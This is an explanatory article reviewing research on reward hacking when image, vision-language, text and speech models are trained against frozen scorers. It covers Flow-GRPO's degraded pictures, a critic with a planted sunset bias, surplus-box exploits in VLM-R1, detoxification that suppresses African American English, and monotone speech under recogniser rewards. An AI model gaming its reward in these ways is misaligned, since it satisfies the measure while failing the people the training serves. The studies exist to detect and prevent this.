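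D²-Align tries to remove the bias from the score. With the generator frozen, it first learns a fixed shift in the prompt's embedding that raises the HPS scores of the generator's own pictures. It then trains the generator with the shifted embeddings, so that gloss raises the score less. The comparison is not quite even, because D²-Align trained the generator for only 20 steps, while the two GRPO methods trained it for 300, and D²-Align's HPS score rose less. Gentler training could explain why variety survived, but not why the range of art styles grew from 0.179 to 0.253. Chen and colleagues also report that adding the learned shift to DanceGRPO, with its other settings unchanged, reduced the collapse.

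Image quality can also decline when a generator is trained against a larger scorer built from far more human data. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built a 27-billion-parameter preference scorer from about 5 million votes. Users of Arena, a public site for comparing models, cast these votes between April 2025 and June 2026, comparing images from more than 100 generators. The researchers trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on this scorer and, separately, on the much older PickScore. In both cases the reward kept rising while actual quality soon levelled off and then declined. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) likewise found that training on PickScore tends to lower image quality.

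Ban and colleagues found two exploits in such runs. Some reward models encouraged garbled text that the prompt hadn't requested, and generators drifted towards photorealism even when the prompt requested a cartoon. Unlike the words in DDPO's turtle picture, which imitated the prompt, this text can't have scored well by being mistaken for the requested content. The drift towards photorealism is hard to recognise in a single picture, so the researchers compared each picture with one that the generator made from the same prompt before this training. The comparison shows directly whether training has made the flaw worse.

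Preference scores still contain useful information. Ban and colleagues combined a preference score with checks that pictures met the prompt's requirements, and gave no positive preference reward to pictures with a known exploit. In blind votes by Arena users, the resulting model scored 1,202 points against 1,133 for the original, which corresponds to the new model winning about 60 percent of direct comparisons.

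### A planted preference for sunsets

In most of these studies, researchers inferred the scorer's bias from its ratings or from the trained generator's pictures. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues planted a bias themselves and measured how much of it reached the generator.

The critic rewrites prompts instead of giving a score, so it isn't a frozen scorer in the usual sense. It also isn't weak, since it is Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model from 2025 with 32 billion parameters. If a user asks for four brown monkeys and the generator draws three, the critic identifies the error and writes a fuller prompt, such as one describing a family of four brown monkeys on a mossy log. This prompt goes to a copy of the generator, called the teacher. Training then pushes the generator to behave on the user's short prompt as the teacher does on the longer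 one.

The researchers added one line to the critic's instructions, telling it always to describe the scene as lit by warm, golden sunset light. In other runs, they told it to describe cold light or the look of a vintage photograph instead. Another vision-language model then estimated how many of the trained generator's pictures had the style named in the added line.

| Generator | Planted style | Before training | After training on the rewritten prompts |
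|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | Sunset | 2.2% | 82.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | Cold light | 7.2% | 52.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | Vintage | 2.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Sunset | 1.4% | 87.1% |
| FLUX.2-klein | Sunset | 2.7% | 85.0% |

The users' prompts hadn't asked for any of these styles. Stable Diffusion's score for following prompts was 19.6 before sunset training and 19.4 after, so it had learned the critic's planted style but almost none of the corrections. Telling the critic not to add details helped little, and the planted style still appeared in 75.5 percent of pictures in a test with that rule.

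The generator inherited the sunsets by copying the example it was learning from. Sunsets earned no reward, and the generator didn't search for a weakness in the critic. The habit can also build up over repeated training. In a variant that updated the teacher from the generator after every round, sunsets reached 98 percent within two rounds.

A critic can also pass on tendencies that nobody deliberately gave it. With its normal instructions, Qwen3-VL-32B added unrequested scenery or lighting in 59 to 74 percent of its rewrites. After Stable Diffusion was trained on these rewrites, the share of its pictures with plain backgrounds fell from 62 to 48 percent. FLUX.2-klein also produced fewer plain backgrounds after training, but Qwen-Image did not with the same training method.

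Li and colleagues' solution, Hindsight Twins, uses two versions of the critic's text that differ only in the corrected detail. One has four monkeys at sunset and the other has three monkeys at sunset. If $v(p)$ is the teacher's prediction of how to turn noise into a picture for prompt $p$, the training target is

$$v^* = v(\text{user's prompt}) + k\,[\,v(\text{four at sunset}) - v(\text{three at sunset})\,]$$

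where $k$ sets the strength of the correction. The sunset appears in both terms of the difference and largely cancels, leaving the change from three to four. With this target, only 2.4 percent of Stable Diffusion's pictures had sunset light, and its score for following prompts rose to 30.2. When the researchers deliberately put the critic's scene changes back into the target at a quarter of the correction's strength, the sunset rate jumped to 95.4 percent.

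Random mistakes by the critic did far less damage than the sunset line, which pushed the generator in the same direction every time. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the valid critiques with critiques of other pictures, the wrong critiques pushed the generator in unrelated directions, and the score with Hindsight Twins fell only from 30.9 to 28.4.

The sunset instruction barely affected the critic's judgments. On identical images from Qwen-Image, the critics told to add sunset or cold light agreed with the ordinary critic on about 99 percent of pass-or-fail decisions. Training a generator on those decisions alone would have given it almost no extra reward for drawing sunsets. A numerical reward can teach a generator to favour sunsets only if sunset pictures score higher, as colourful ones do with HPS, whereas a written prompt can convey that preference even when it doesn't affect the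 critic's verdicts.

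## Training against object detectors, box overlap and text readers

An object detector or a text reader checks something with a right answer, such as the number of dogs in a picture or the spelling on a sign. A reward built on one should therefore leave less room for error than a preference score, which sums up taste. Training on such rewards has produced large gains, and much of the gain is real, but it has also damaged pictures in ways that a better detector would not have prevented.

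### What Flow-GRPO gained

In the Flow-GRPO experiments, Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator from 2024. This type of generator normally turns the same starting noise into the same picture. GRPO needs varied pictures to compare, so the researchers added fresh noise at each step of generation during training. The model generated 24 pictures per prompt, and to save time it used 10 steps for each instead of the usual 40.

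In one run, GenEval's detector-based judge supplied the reward. The researchers built the training prompts from GenEval's templates, removed those that matched test prompts, and drew about 70 percent of them from the position and counting tasks, where the generator was weak. Counting prompts used the graded reward from the three-cats example. On colour and position prompts, the policy received part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for the right colour or position.

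The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, above the 0.84 of OpenAI's GPT-4o. These are the scores by task:

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colour | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Two objects with different colours | 0.52 | 0.86 |

In a separate run, the reward came from a text reader, a model that transcribes the writing in a picture. Every prompt asked for a sign with particular words on it, and GPT-4o wrote 20,000 of these prompts. The reward was

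$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\; 0\right)$$

where $N_e$ is the number of character edits and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the requested text, so the fraction is the same character error rate that speech training uses. If the prompt asks for "BAKERY" and the reader finds "BAKRY", one edit in six characters gives a reward of 0.83. Text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.92. This accuracy is simply the average reward on 1,000 test prompts, so it doesn't provide an independent check on the reader.

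### Equal rewards, unequal pictures

Liu and colleagues repeated both runs without the KL penalty. They then used each generator to make images for DrawBench, a varied set of prompts unrelated to the training tasks, and scored the images with models that were not used in these runs. DeQA rates distortion and loss of detail, and ImageReward and UnifiedReward predict human preference.

| Generator | Score on its own task | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
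|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.59 (text) | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text, with penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |

Both GenEval runs ended with a score of 0.95, but without the penalty, DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77 and ImageReward halved. With the penalty, DeQA hardly changed and ImageReward improved.

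The loss of quality did not raise the final score, so it doesn't look like adversarial exploitation. It fits an inherited blind spot better, since the reward is the same for a sharp picture and a smeared one. Without a penalty, nothing preserves the quality. Even a flawless detector would have given the same rewards, because a smeared picture of three dogs still contains three dogs.

With the penalty, the generator took longer to train but reached the same reward and kept its picture quality, so the penalty also did more than stop training early.

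The penalised runs may still have defects that these measures miss. In the test by Hong and colleagues, DeQA distinguished clean pictures from deformed ones no better than chance, and ImageReward was right only 68 percent of the time. A stable DeQA score is therefore weak evidence that pictures don't have extra limbs. Liu and colleagues say their results show very little reward hacking, but acknowledge that it still occurs for certain prompts.

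### A second paper with a darker description

In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran the Flow-GRPO method and described severe reward hacking, with pictures too degraded for practical use. These runs had no KL penalty, so they need not contradict the original paper and should be compared with the unpenalised rows above.

| Generator | Score on its own task | HPS | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
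|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.58 (text) | 0.293 | 1.06 | 3.31 |
| GenEval, Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.236 | 0.85 | 3.05 |
| GenEval, GRPO-Guard | 0.95 | 0.254 | 0.87 | 3.22 |
| Text, Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.274 | 0.82 | 3.07 |
| Text, GRPO-Guard | 0.93 | 0.286 | 1.06 | 3.29 |

Training on GenEval lowered ImageReward by 0.21 in the later measurements and by 0.43 in Liu and colleagues' original run without the penalty. The teams used different test prompts, so the two drops aren't strictly comparable, but the later measurements show no clear sign of more hacking than in the original run.

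Training without the penalty is realistic, because computing it is slow. Wang and Yu (2025) left it out of most of their experiments in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* for that reason, but kept it for GenEval, where runs without it degraded badly or collapsed. Their repeat of Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 without the penalty and 0.97 with it.

Wang and colleagues trace part of the damage to the limit that GRPO places on each update. For every drawing step, training computes a ratio: how likely the new policy makes that step, divided by how likely the previous policy made it. When the ratio for a well-rewarded picture rises above a set limit, the picture stops pushing the policy further. In an image generator, each step is a predicted mean plus Gaussian noise, and the average logarithm of the ratio is

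$$\mathbb{E}[\log r] = -\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is how far the update has moved the predicted mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The average is negative after any change, so the ratios sit mostly below 1. In the Flow-GRPO runs, no well-rewarded picture ever hit the upper limit, which left the strongest pushes unchecked.

GRPO-Guard recentres the ratios and evens out update sizes across drawing steps. At nearly the same reward, it restored most of the lost quality in the text run but only a little in the GenEval run. People who compared 100 pairs of pictures for each task also preferred the image quality of its results to Flow-GRPO's. They compared two trained generators, so their votes don't show how far either had fallen below the original. GRPO-Guard also used a lower learning rate, which may explain some of its advantage. Still, training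 against the same frozen scorer did quite different amounts of damage under different update rules, so the scorer's quality alone doesn't determine how much hacking occurs.

The correction also works alongside the KL penalty. The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* reports text-reader runs with a penalty of 0.04, where using both led to faster learning and a higher final held-out score than Flow-GRPO with the penalty alone.

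Held-out scores can also miss damage altogether. When Wang and colleagues trained on PickScore, all three scores in the table rose, yet the generator drew nearly the same face from different starting noise and distorted the proportions of bodies. PickScore and the other preference scorers give high scores to similar kinds of images, so they are poor checks on one another.

### Signs that fill the picture

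In pictures that Wang and colleagues saved during the text-reader run, the writing took up more and more of the image until the scene around it had almost disappeared. The generator's GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52, so it had also become worse at drawing the requested objects. Training on GenEval instead left text accuracy unchanged at about 0.59.

Large letters on a plain background are probably easier for the text reader to transcribe, in which case the policy was adapting to the text reader's limits. The formula also scores only the letters. If the prompt asks for a sign in a busy street, a picture of only the sign can earn full marks. A perfect text reader would remove the incentive to enlarge the letters for legibility, but the policy still wouldn't be rewarded for drawing the street.

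Wang and Yu found that the harm done by noise in the graded pictures also depends on the scorer. Flow-GRPO injects noise that remains visible in the pictures the scorer grades, although the finished generator's pictures don't have it. Removing this noise sped up training on GenEval but left the final score about the same. With PickScore and the generator FLUX.1-dev, removing it raised the final score from 23.90 to 24.25. The noise apparently left objects clear enough for the detector to recognise but made the preference scorer's rankings less reliable.

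### How a generator can score 95 percent

The GenEval score of 0.95 looks odd given the human re-grading by Kamath and colleagues. Two newer generators scored about 0.75 and 0.81 on GenEval, although people accepted more than 92 percent of their pictures.

A score of 0.95 means that the judge rejected about 5 pictures in 100. Suppose people would accept 90 of those 100. Even if all 5 rejected pictures were correct, the judge would have rejected less than 6 percent of the correct ones, whereas it rejected at least 19 percent of Gemini's correct pictures. The two rates could match only if about 26 or fewer of the 100 pictures were correct. So unless most of the trained generator's pictures are wrong, the detector recognises the correct ones much more reliably than it recognises Gemini's.

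The likely explanation is that the policy learned to draw what the detector recognises. This is inferred, since no one has measured the judge's error rate on this generator before and after training. As in the dining-table example, unusual angles, styles and overlaps would have become rarer over many updates. The judge rejected at least 7 and 10 percent of correct pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 medium and 3.5 large, two close relatives of the untrained generator, so training had room to reduce such rejections.

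Two observations fit this explanation. Hong and colleagues' detector-trained generators drew simpler scenes with the objects in the centre. Wang and colleagues examined the early drawing steps of an over-trained generator and found plain, uniform layouts that typically contained only the main subjects, such as a dog and a table.

The rise to 0.99 still came mainly from better placement of objects rather than easier recognition. Before training, the judge passed 78 percent of pictures for prompts that only asked for two objects, but just 24 percent for prompts that also specified their position. It could presumably find both objects in most of the failed position pictures, so the generator must usually have put them in the wrong place or too close together for the judge's distance rule.

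The improvement also carried over to new tasks. In a run that trained on only 60 of the object classes, the score on the other 20 rose from 0.64 to 0.90. After training on counts of two to four, the generator drew five or six objects correctly 48 percent of the time, up from 13 percent. The same judge graded both tests. T2I-CompBench++ is a benchmark with different prompts and its own automatic grading. On it, the score for spatial relations in the picture plane rose from 0.285 to 0.545 and the score for number rose from 0.593 to 0.675, but the texture score fell from 0.734 to 0.724. The generator therefore learned to compose pictures better, and probably also adapted its style to the detector.

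People could test the inference by grading the same generator's pictures before and after training. If the inference is right, the judge should reject a smaller share of correct pictures after training. GenEval 2 could provide an easier test, because its judge doesn't use the old detector.

*Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports GenEval 2 scores for generators trained with GenEval 2's own judge as one of the rewards. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium started at 12.4 and ended between 39.9 and 51.6, depending on the training method. Kamath and colleagues' strict grading gave Gemini 44.6. If both teams used the same version of the score, as the low starting value suggests, an open generator trained on this newer judge can outscore one of the generators that people rated best, the same pattern seen with an older judge. The training prompts came from the benchmark's templates, so some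 of the gain may be real skill at that kind of prompt.

Ping and colleagues also trained on the GenEval 2 reward alone. On unrelated prompts, PickScore, CLIP score and HPS rose and then fell as training continued. This pattern is typical of overoptimisation, although all three measures are themselves models. Their method replaces the noisy ratio with an exact calculation of how far each update moves the policy, and it reduced the later decline.

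### Hacking a formula when the boxes are right

Reward hacking also occurs when no perception model helps compute the reward. *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports it in a version of Qwen2.5-VL with about 3 billion parameters. During training, the model listed a box and a label for each requested object in a picture, and a program computed the reward by comparing this list with annotated boxes from a dataset.

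The reward was based on average precision, the standard measure of object detection. To compute it, a program goes down the policy's list of boxes and, at each correct one, records what share of the boxes so far are correct. It then averages these shares over all the true objects. If a picture contains two dogs and the policy lists two correct boxes followed by six surplus ones, the average precision is still 1, because the surplus boxes come after the last correct one. A policy that is unsure where the dogs are can therefore gain by adding guesses at the end of its list.

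Shen and colleagues multiply the average precision by a factor for surplus boxes:

$$s = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\text{number of true boxes}}{\text{number of predicted boxes}}\right)$$

In the example, the factor is 2/8, so the reward drops from 1 to 0.25. The review *Object Detection with Multimodal Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the factor as a guard against reward hacking. Shen and colleagues report that after they redesigned the reward, the policy began to reason about whether an object was present before giving its box.

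In *HOI-R1* (Chen, Xiong and Yanai, 2025), the policy finds pairs of a person and an object, such as a rider and a bicycle. It could use a related trick, listing one pair several times to collect the same reward repeatedly. To prevent this, a pair earns no further reward if its boxes overlap those of an earlier pair with an IoU above 0.5. For the overlap reward, each true pair is also matched with at most one predicted pair.

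The rule also withholds reward from some correct answers. As written, the formula requires both the person's box and the object's box to differ from all earlier ones. If someone rides a bicycle while holding a phone, the second pair repeats the person's box and loses its reward. The patch to the reward formula thus creates a new problem by discouraging complete answers.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MedForge*, use a formula that leaves the size of the box unchecked. Their policy finds the part of a medical scan that an image editor has altered. A program locates the true region by comparing the original scan with the altered one. The reward depends on coverage, the share of the true region that lies inside the policy's box:

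$$C = \frac{\text{area of the true region inside the box}}{\text{area of the true region}}$$

Suppose the altered region takes up 5 percent of the scan. A box of the right size that is half a width off has a coverage of 0.5 and an IoU of one third. A box around the whole scan has a coverage of 1 and an IoU of 0.05. The reward is therefore higher for the useless box than for the nearly correct one. The researchers chose coverage because they wanted the model's explanation to refer to the right area and didn't need exact borders.

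The policy did not enlarge its boxes much. Average IoU was 0.30 before reinforcement learning and 0.31 after, and boxes that grew to fill the scan would have lowered it sharply. The model had first trained on examples with correct boxes, so it may rarely have produced a huge box that the reward could reinforce. An IoU of 0.31 is still low. If the boxes covered the whole altered region, they would be about three times its size, and the reward would give the policy no reason to shrink them.

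All three cases would occur even if every annotation were perfect, because the program correctly computes a quantity that differs from what people want. A larger or newer perception model wouldn't help, so developers have to change the formula. But when GenEval's detector labels a toothbrush as a bird, the formula is reasonable and the perception is wrong. By this test, the formula causes the smeared pictures in Flow-GRPO's unpenalised runs and at least part of the loss of scenery around the signs. The likely drift towards pictures that are easy for the detector comes from the detector itself.

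### When a policy can surpass a perception model

Rewards based on annotations also aren't limited by another model's ability. Grounding DINO, a specialised detector with 341 million parameters, scored 55.0 on the detection benchmark ODinW, while the untrained Qwen2.5-VL, which is about ten times larger, scored 37.5. If Grounding DINO had supplied the boxes for the reward, the policy would have been trained to reproduce its mistakes. The boxes came from annotations instead, so the trained policy could outperform existing detectors where its knowledge of language helped. It scored 31.0 on OVDEval, a harder detection benchmark, the best result at the time. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 29.1 without this training.

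A frozen segmentation model can also turn the policy's choice of a box or a point into an outline of the object, which a program then compares with the annotated outline. This limits exploitation, because a high reward requires an outline that matches the annotation. But a correct choice can earn a low reward if the segmentation model traces the object badly, and the policy may learn to place its boxes where the tracing works best. The policy can become better than the segmentation model at deciding which object a question refers to, such as the goalkeeper in a football match, but the outlines can't be more accurate than the segmentation model is able to draw.

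## Training language and speech models against toxicity classifiers and speech recognisers

Toxicity classifiers and speech recognisers each measure one narrow property of an output. A non-toxic sentence can still be uninformative, and a recording that is easy to transcribe can still be tiresome to listen to. Models steered by these scorers have usually improved on the measured property, but have often become worse in some way the scorer doesn't measure.

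### How far toxicity scores fell

An early study of these side effects, by Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, did not use reinforcement learning. The team, at DeepMind, steered a language model with 1.4 billion parameters in three other ways:

- Training-set filtering removed web documents that Perspective API scored above a threshold, and the team trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22 percent of the documents.
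- Output filtering had the model write up to four continuations of a text. A separate classifier built on BERT accepted the first one with a score below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none passed. This is a form of best-of-n selection.
- PPLM, an existing method, adjusted the model's internal activations as it wrote, following the gradient of a small toxicity classifier.

The test used RealToxicityPrompts. The model continued each prompt 25 times, and the table gives the share of prompts for which Perspective scored at least one continuation above 0.5.

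| Model | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings | No opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Strict training-set filter | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% | 1% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% | 5% |
| All three | 8% | 1% | 0% |

The team then asked 49 annotators to rate samples of the text. Their toxicity ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so the methods reduced toxicity. But after strong steering, most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 were harmless. An advertisement for double-bass lessons scored 0.95. Among texts that scored above 0.5, 30.2 percent of those from the strictly filtered model contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1 percent of those from the unsteered model.

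This can happen even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose it flags 90 percent of toxic texts and 1 percent of harmless ones. If 10 percent of all texts are toxic, about 91 percent of the flagged texts are toxic. If steering reduces toxic texts to 0.1 percent of the total, only about 8 percent of the flagged texts are toxic, and further steering would mostly discourage harmless text. This is a capability ceiling, because the score can keep falling after it stops tracking real improvements. Welbl and colleagues drew a similar conclusion, though cautiously, because very few high-scoring texts remained after the strongest steering.

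### What the models lost

Welbl and colleagues measured the damage with the *loss*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting existing text. The strict training-set filter raised the loss by 7 percent on the least toxic web documents and by 34 percent on those that Perspective scored 0.5 or higher. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, accuracy fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent. An unfiltered model about a third of the size scored 41.9 percent.

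Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for text by or about some groups than others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about women. It also raised the loss more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in mainstream English. Among the ethnic groups tested, the loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans. The unfiltered model had predicted those sentences best, so unfamiliarity with the text can't easily explain the increase.

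Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, had already reported the same pattern in GPT-2. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in mainstream English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

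GeDi, another method, steers a model by combining its word probabilities with those of a smaller model. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on mainstream English. This ratio rose with steering strength throughout the range tested, reaching almost 400 at the strongest setting shown, which was extreme.

Crowdworkers also compared the steered models' continuations with those of ordinary GPT-2, using 50 openings in each dialect. The steered models did worse on topic, fluency and style when the opening was in African American English. All of them tended to change the subject. Welbl and colleagues found almost no loss of grammar or coherence overall, but their raters didn't judge quality separately for each dialect. An average over all prompts can therefore miss damage to one group of users.

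### From a biased label to a missing dialect

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training labels, from which a classifier learns to associate African American English and words such as "gay" and "Muslim" with toxicity. In Welbl and colleagues' data, Perspective scored 27.9 percent of tweets in African American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4 percent of those in mainstream English. Some of this difference may reflect content, since the two sets of tweets were not translations of each other.

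Steering a model with these scores carries the difference between the groups into the text the model is trained on or generates. A training-set filter that removed every tweet scoring above 0.5 would keep 72 percent of the first group and 85 percent of the second. The actual filters used much lower thresholds, and African American English made up only 0.07 percent of the web documents before filtering.

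Reinforcement learning could magnify the same bias much more. The average toxicity scores of the two groups of tweets were 0.36 and 0.26. Suppose a reply in African American English also scores 0.10 higher than an equivalent reply in mainstream English, and the reward is 1 minus the score. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.04$, the odds of writing in the dialect under the optimal policy are lower by a factor of $e^{0.10/0.04}$, or about 12. A policy that used the dialect in 10 percent of its replies before training would end up using it in about 1 percent.

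Finally, a model that has learned to treat a dialect as improbable also becomes worse at understanding it, because it predicts the dialect poorly in users' messages. This fits the off-topic continuations that the crowdworkers noticed. Neither team repeated its experiment with an unbiased classifier and everything else unchanged, so it is uncertain how much of the damage came from biased labels.

This is an inherited blind spot. The policy acquires the classifier's bias, and the toxicity score can't reveal it because the same bias makes the change look like an improvement. Average loss can hide it too. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the texts it is meant to reject, then

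$$\text{increase in loss per token} \;\le\; \frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

where $n$ is the length of the document in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a filter accepts only one in 100 million texts about female actors. For a document of 500 tokens, the loss rises by at most 0.037 per token, about 1 percent of the unsteered model's loss on such text. The model could practically stop writing about women without a noticeable change in this measure.

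### A reward corrected for identity bias

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, tried to correct the classifier before using it as a reward. For their method, Reinforce-Detoxify, they trained a BERT classifier on 1.8 million online comments to detect toxicity, identify the type of abuse, and recognise mentions of gender, religion, race and sexual orientation. The tasks beyond detecting toxicity were meant to help the classifier distinguish mentioning a group from attacking one. Precision, the share of flagged comments that were toxic, rose from 83 to 89 percent, and the share of toxic comments detected rose from 71 to 90 percent.

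The team then trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 against the frozen classifier, using PPO (an older reinforcement-learning method related to GRPO) with a KL penalty. They tested the model by generating 20 continuations for each of a set of Wikipedia openings about different groups. They measured toxicity as the share of openings with at least one continuation that Perspective scored 0.5 or higher.

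| Subject of the opening | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 2% | 71 | 78 |
| Men | 43% | 2% | 73 | 76 |
| African Americans | 45% | 2% | 83 | 78 |
| European Americans | 37% | 2% | 84 | 83 |
| Asian Americans | 37% | 3% | 81 | 79 |
| Latino Americans | 43% | 2% | 81 | 74 |
| Religion | 45% | 2% | 71 | 95 |

The gaps in toxicity between most groups nearly disappeared, and only the text about religion became much less natural, as measured by perplexity. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the correction prevented a loss of coverage. Faal and colleagues measured the perplexity of text their model wrote, whereas Xu and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text written by people. A model could write fluent, bland sentences about African Americans and still fail to understand African American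 English. Faal and colleagues also used no human raters. Perspective scored the toxicity, and Jigsaw, which runs Perspective, published the comments used to train the reward classifier, so Perspective may share some of the classifier's errors.

Without the KL penalty, the policy wrote gibberish. One continuation repeated "the relationship with" until it reached the length limit. The classifier correctly scored this text as non-toxic, so the gibberish shows an inherited blind spot rather than adversarial exploitation. A perfect toxicity classifier would not have penalised it either, just as a perfect object detector would not have penalised Flow-GRPO's smeared pictures.

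### Toxicity rewards in recent work

Researchers still train small language models this way, often to test new training methods. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) follows Hugging Face's worked example, using a frozen hate-speech detector as the reward and a second classifier to evaluate the trained model. The second classifier's name, da-electra-hatespeech-detection, suggests that it was built for Danish. If so, it would be unreliable on English text, even though it is independent of the reward.

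*RL-IF* (2026) makes a more careful comparison between two trained models by matching them on toxicity, so neither can look more fluent merely because training changed it less. It uses a separate language model to measure fluency, and also counts repeated phrases and distinct word sequences. The paper's own method did better than ordinary training on all these measures.

Fluency measures can be misleading, however. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists results for a larger GPT-2 in which PPO reduced the probability of toxicity from 25 to 4 percent. Perplexity fell from 25.6 to 14.3, which usually counts as an improvement. But the share of distinct word pairs also fell, from 0.87 to 0.80, so the text may simply have become more predictable.

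Progress can also stall regardless of the classifier, because as training succeeds the policy seldom produces its worst outputs and so has few chances to learn to avoid them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this by searching for low-scoring outputs during training. In a small test with a toxicity classifier, the method reached about the same average reward as standard training and produced fewer bad outputs, so standard training had been limited partly by a shortage of bad examples.

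Leading developers have described scorers for their chatbots that assess more than toxicity. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, a language model compares answers against written principles, and a second model trained on those comparisons supplies the reward. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, use a language model to check specific statements about an answer, such as whether a refusal is judgmental. Developers can instruct such a grader not to treat mentioning a group as abuse, but this doesn't guarantee fair treatment of dialects. Mire and colleagues tested reward models that were not toxicity classifiers and found that they were less accurate on African American English.

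### Accurate speech that listeners disliked

A speech recogniser's transcript can be checked against the intended text, so it leaves less room for prejudice than a toxicity score. But a transcript leaves out most of what makes speech pleasant, including prosody, which is the pitch, rhythm and phrasing of speech. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (Shin, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) showed how much this can matter.

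They started from a Korean speech generator with about 1 billion parameters, adapted to 18 hours of recordings of one call-centre agent. They then trained it with GRPO on 1.6 million texts. The reward combined the character error rate with a likelihood measure, both based on the recogniser Whisper:

$$R = \frac{1}{0.6/U_c + 0.4/U_\ell}$$

$U_c$ and $U_\ell$ convert the two measures to scores between 0 and 1, where 1 is best. This weighted harmonic mean stays low if either score is low.

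For the test, 27 people cast 596 votes in blind comparisons, choosing the recording with the more natural pitch and flow. The researchers converted the votes to Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means winning about 91 percent of the time.

| Model | Character error rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 2.90% | 1150 |
| GRPO on transcription | 2.20% | 754 |
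| GRPO on transcription and speaker similarity | 42.63% | 879 |
| Human comparisons, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| Human comparisons, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| Human comparisons, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

Training with GRPO on a transcription reward gave the lowest error rate but also the lowest rating, below those of three commercial systems. The rating fell by 396 points, which is far too large a drop to be chance. The pitch range had narrowed, and the speech sounded nearly monotone.

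The flat intonation is the clearest inherited blind spot among the speech experiments. The words were mostly correct, so Whisper wasn't scoring bad pronunciation as good. But a transcript doesn't record intonation, so the reward didn't penalise its loss. Flat speech may also be easier to transcribe, in which case the reward would have pushed the policy towards it.

Such rewards don't always cause this collapse. Liu, Hu and colleagues got more natural speech by adding a recogniser's probabilities to the character-error reward. They used only 4,000 sentences, so the much longer Korean training may explain some of the difference. Shin and colleagues also don't report a KL coefficient for their GRPO runs, and a weak penalty would have made the collapse more likely.

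The team tried to restore expression by adding a score for similarity to the target speaker's voice. Similarity rose, but many recordings ran on long after the text had ended, and the error rate reached 42.6 percent. Shin and colleagues suggest that the policy had partly hacked the reward. The reward formula gives some reason to doubt this, because a transcription score of 0.1 would keep the total reward at only 0.18 even with perfect scores on the other two measures. Unstable training is therefore at least as plausible as reward hacking, and a record of the total reward would help to tell them apart.

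Speaker similarity has worked better as a reward elsewhere. In *SwanVoice*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave it the same weight as a score from a recogniser of individual speech sounds and added a penalty for moving away from the original model. They noticed more expressive speech after this training, though only by informal inspection.

Shin and colleagues had more success with human judgments. In each round, people compared 200 pairs of new recordings, and the researchers trained the model directly on those choices with Direct Preference Optimization, using the previous round's model as the reference model. After two rounds, or 400 comparisons, the rating reached 1190.

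Using human comparisons clearly avoided the collapse seen with GRPO, but it isn't clear that it improved the original model. Only the second round finished above the original, and its 40-point lead corresponds to winning about 56 percent of comparisons. If the votes were spread evenly over the nine rated systems, each took part in about 130 comparisons, too few to establish such a small lead.

### Slower speech, and terms to prevent it

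Recogniser rewards also tend to slow speech down. *CosyVoice 2* (2024) noted that one of its models spoke more slowly than real recordings, which made its speech easier for recognisers to transcribe.

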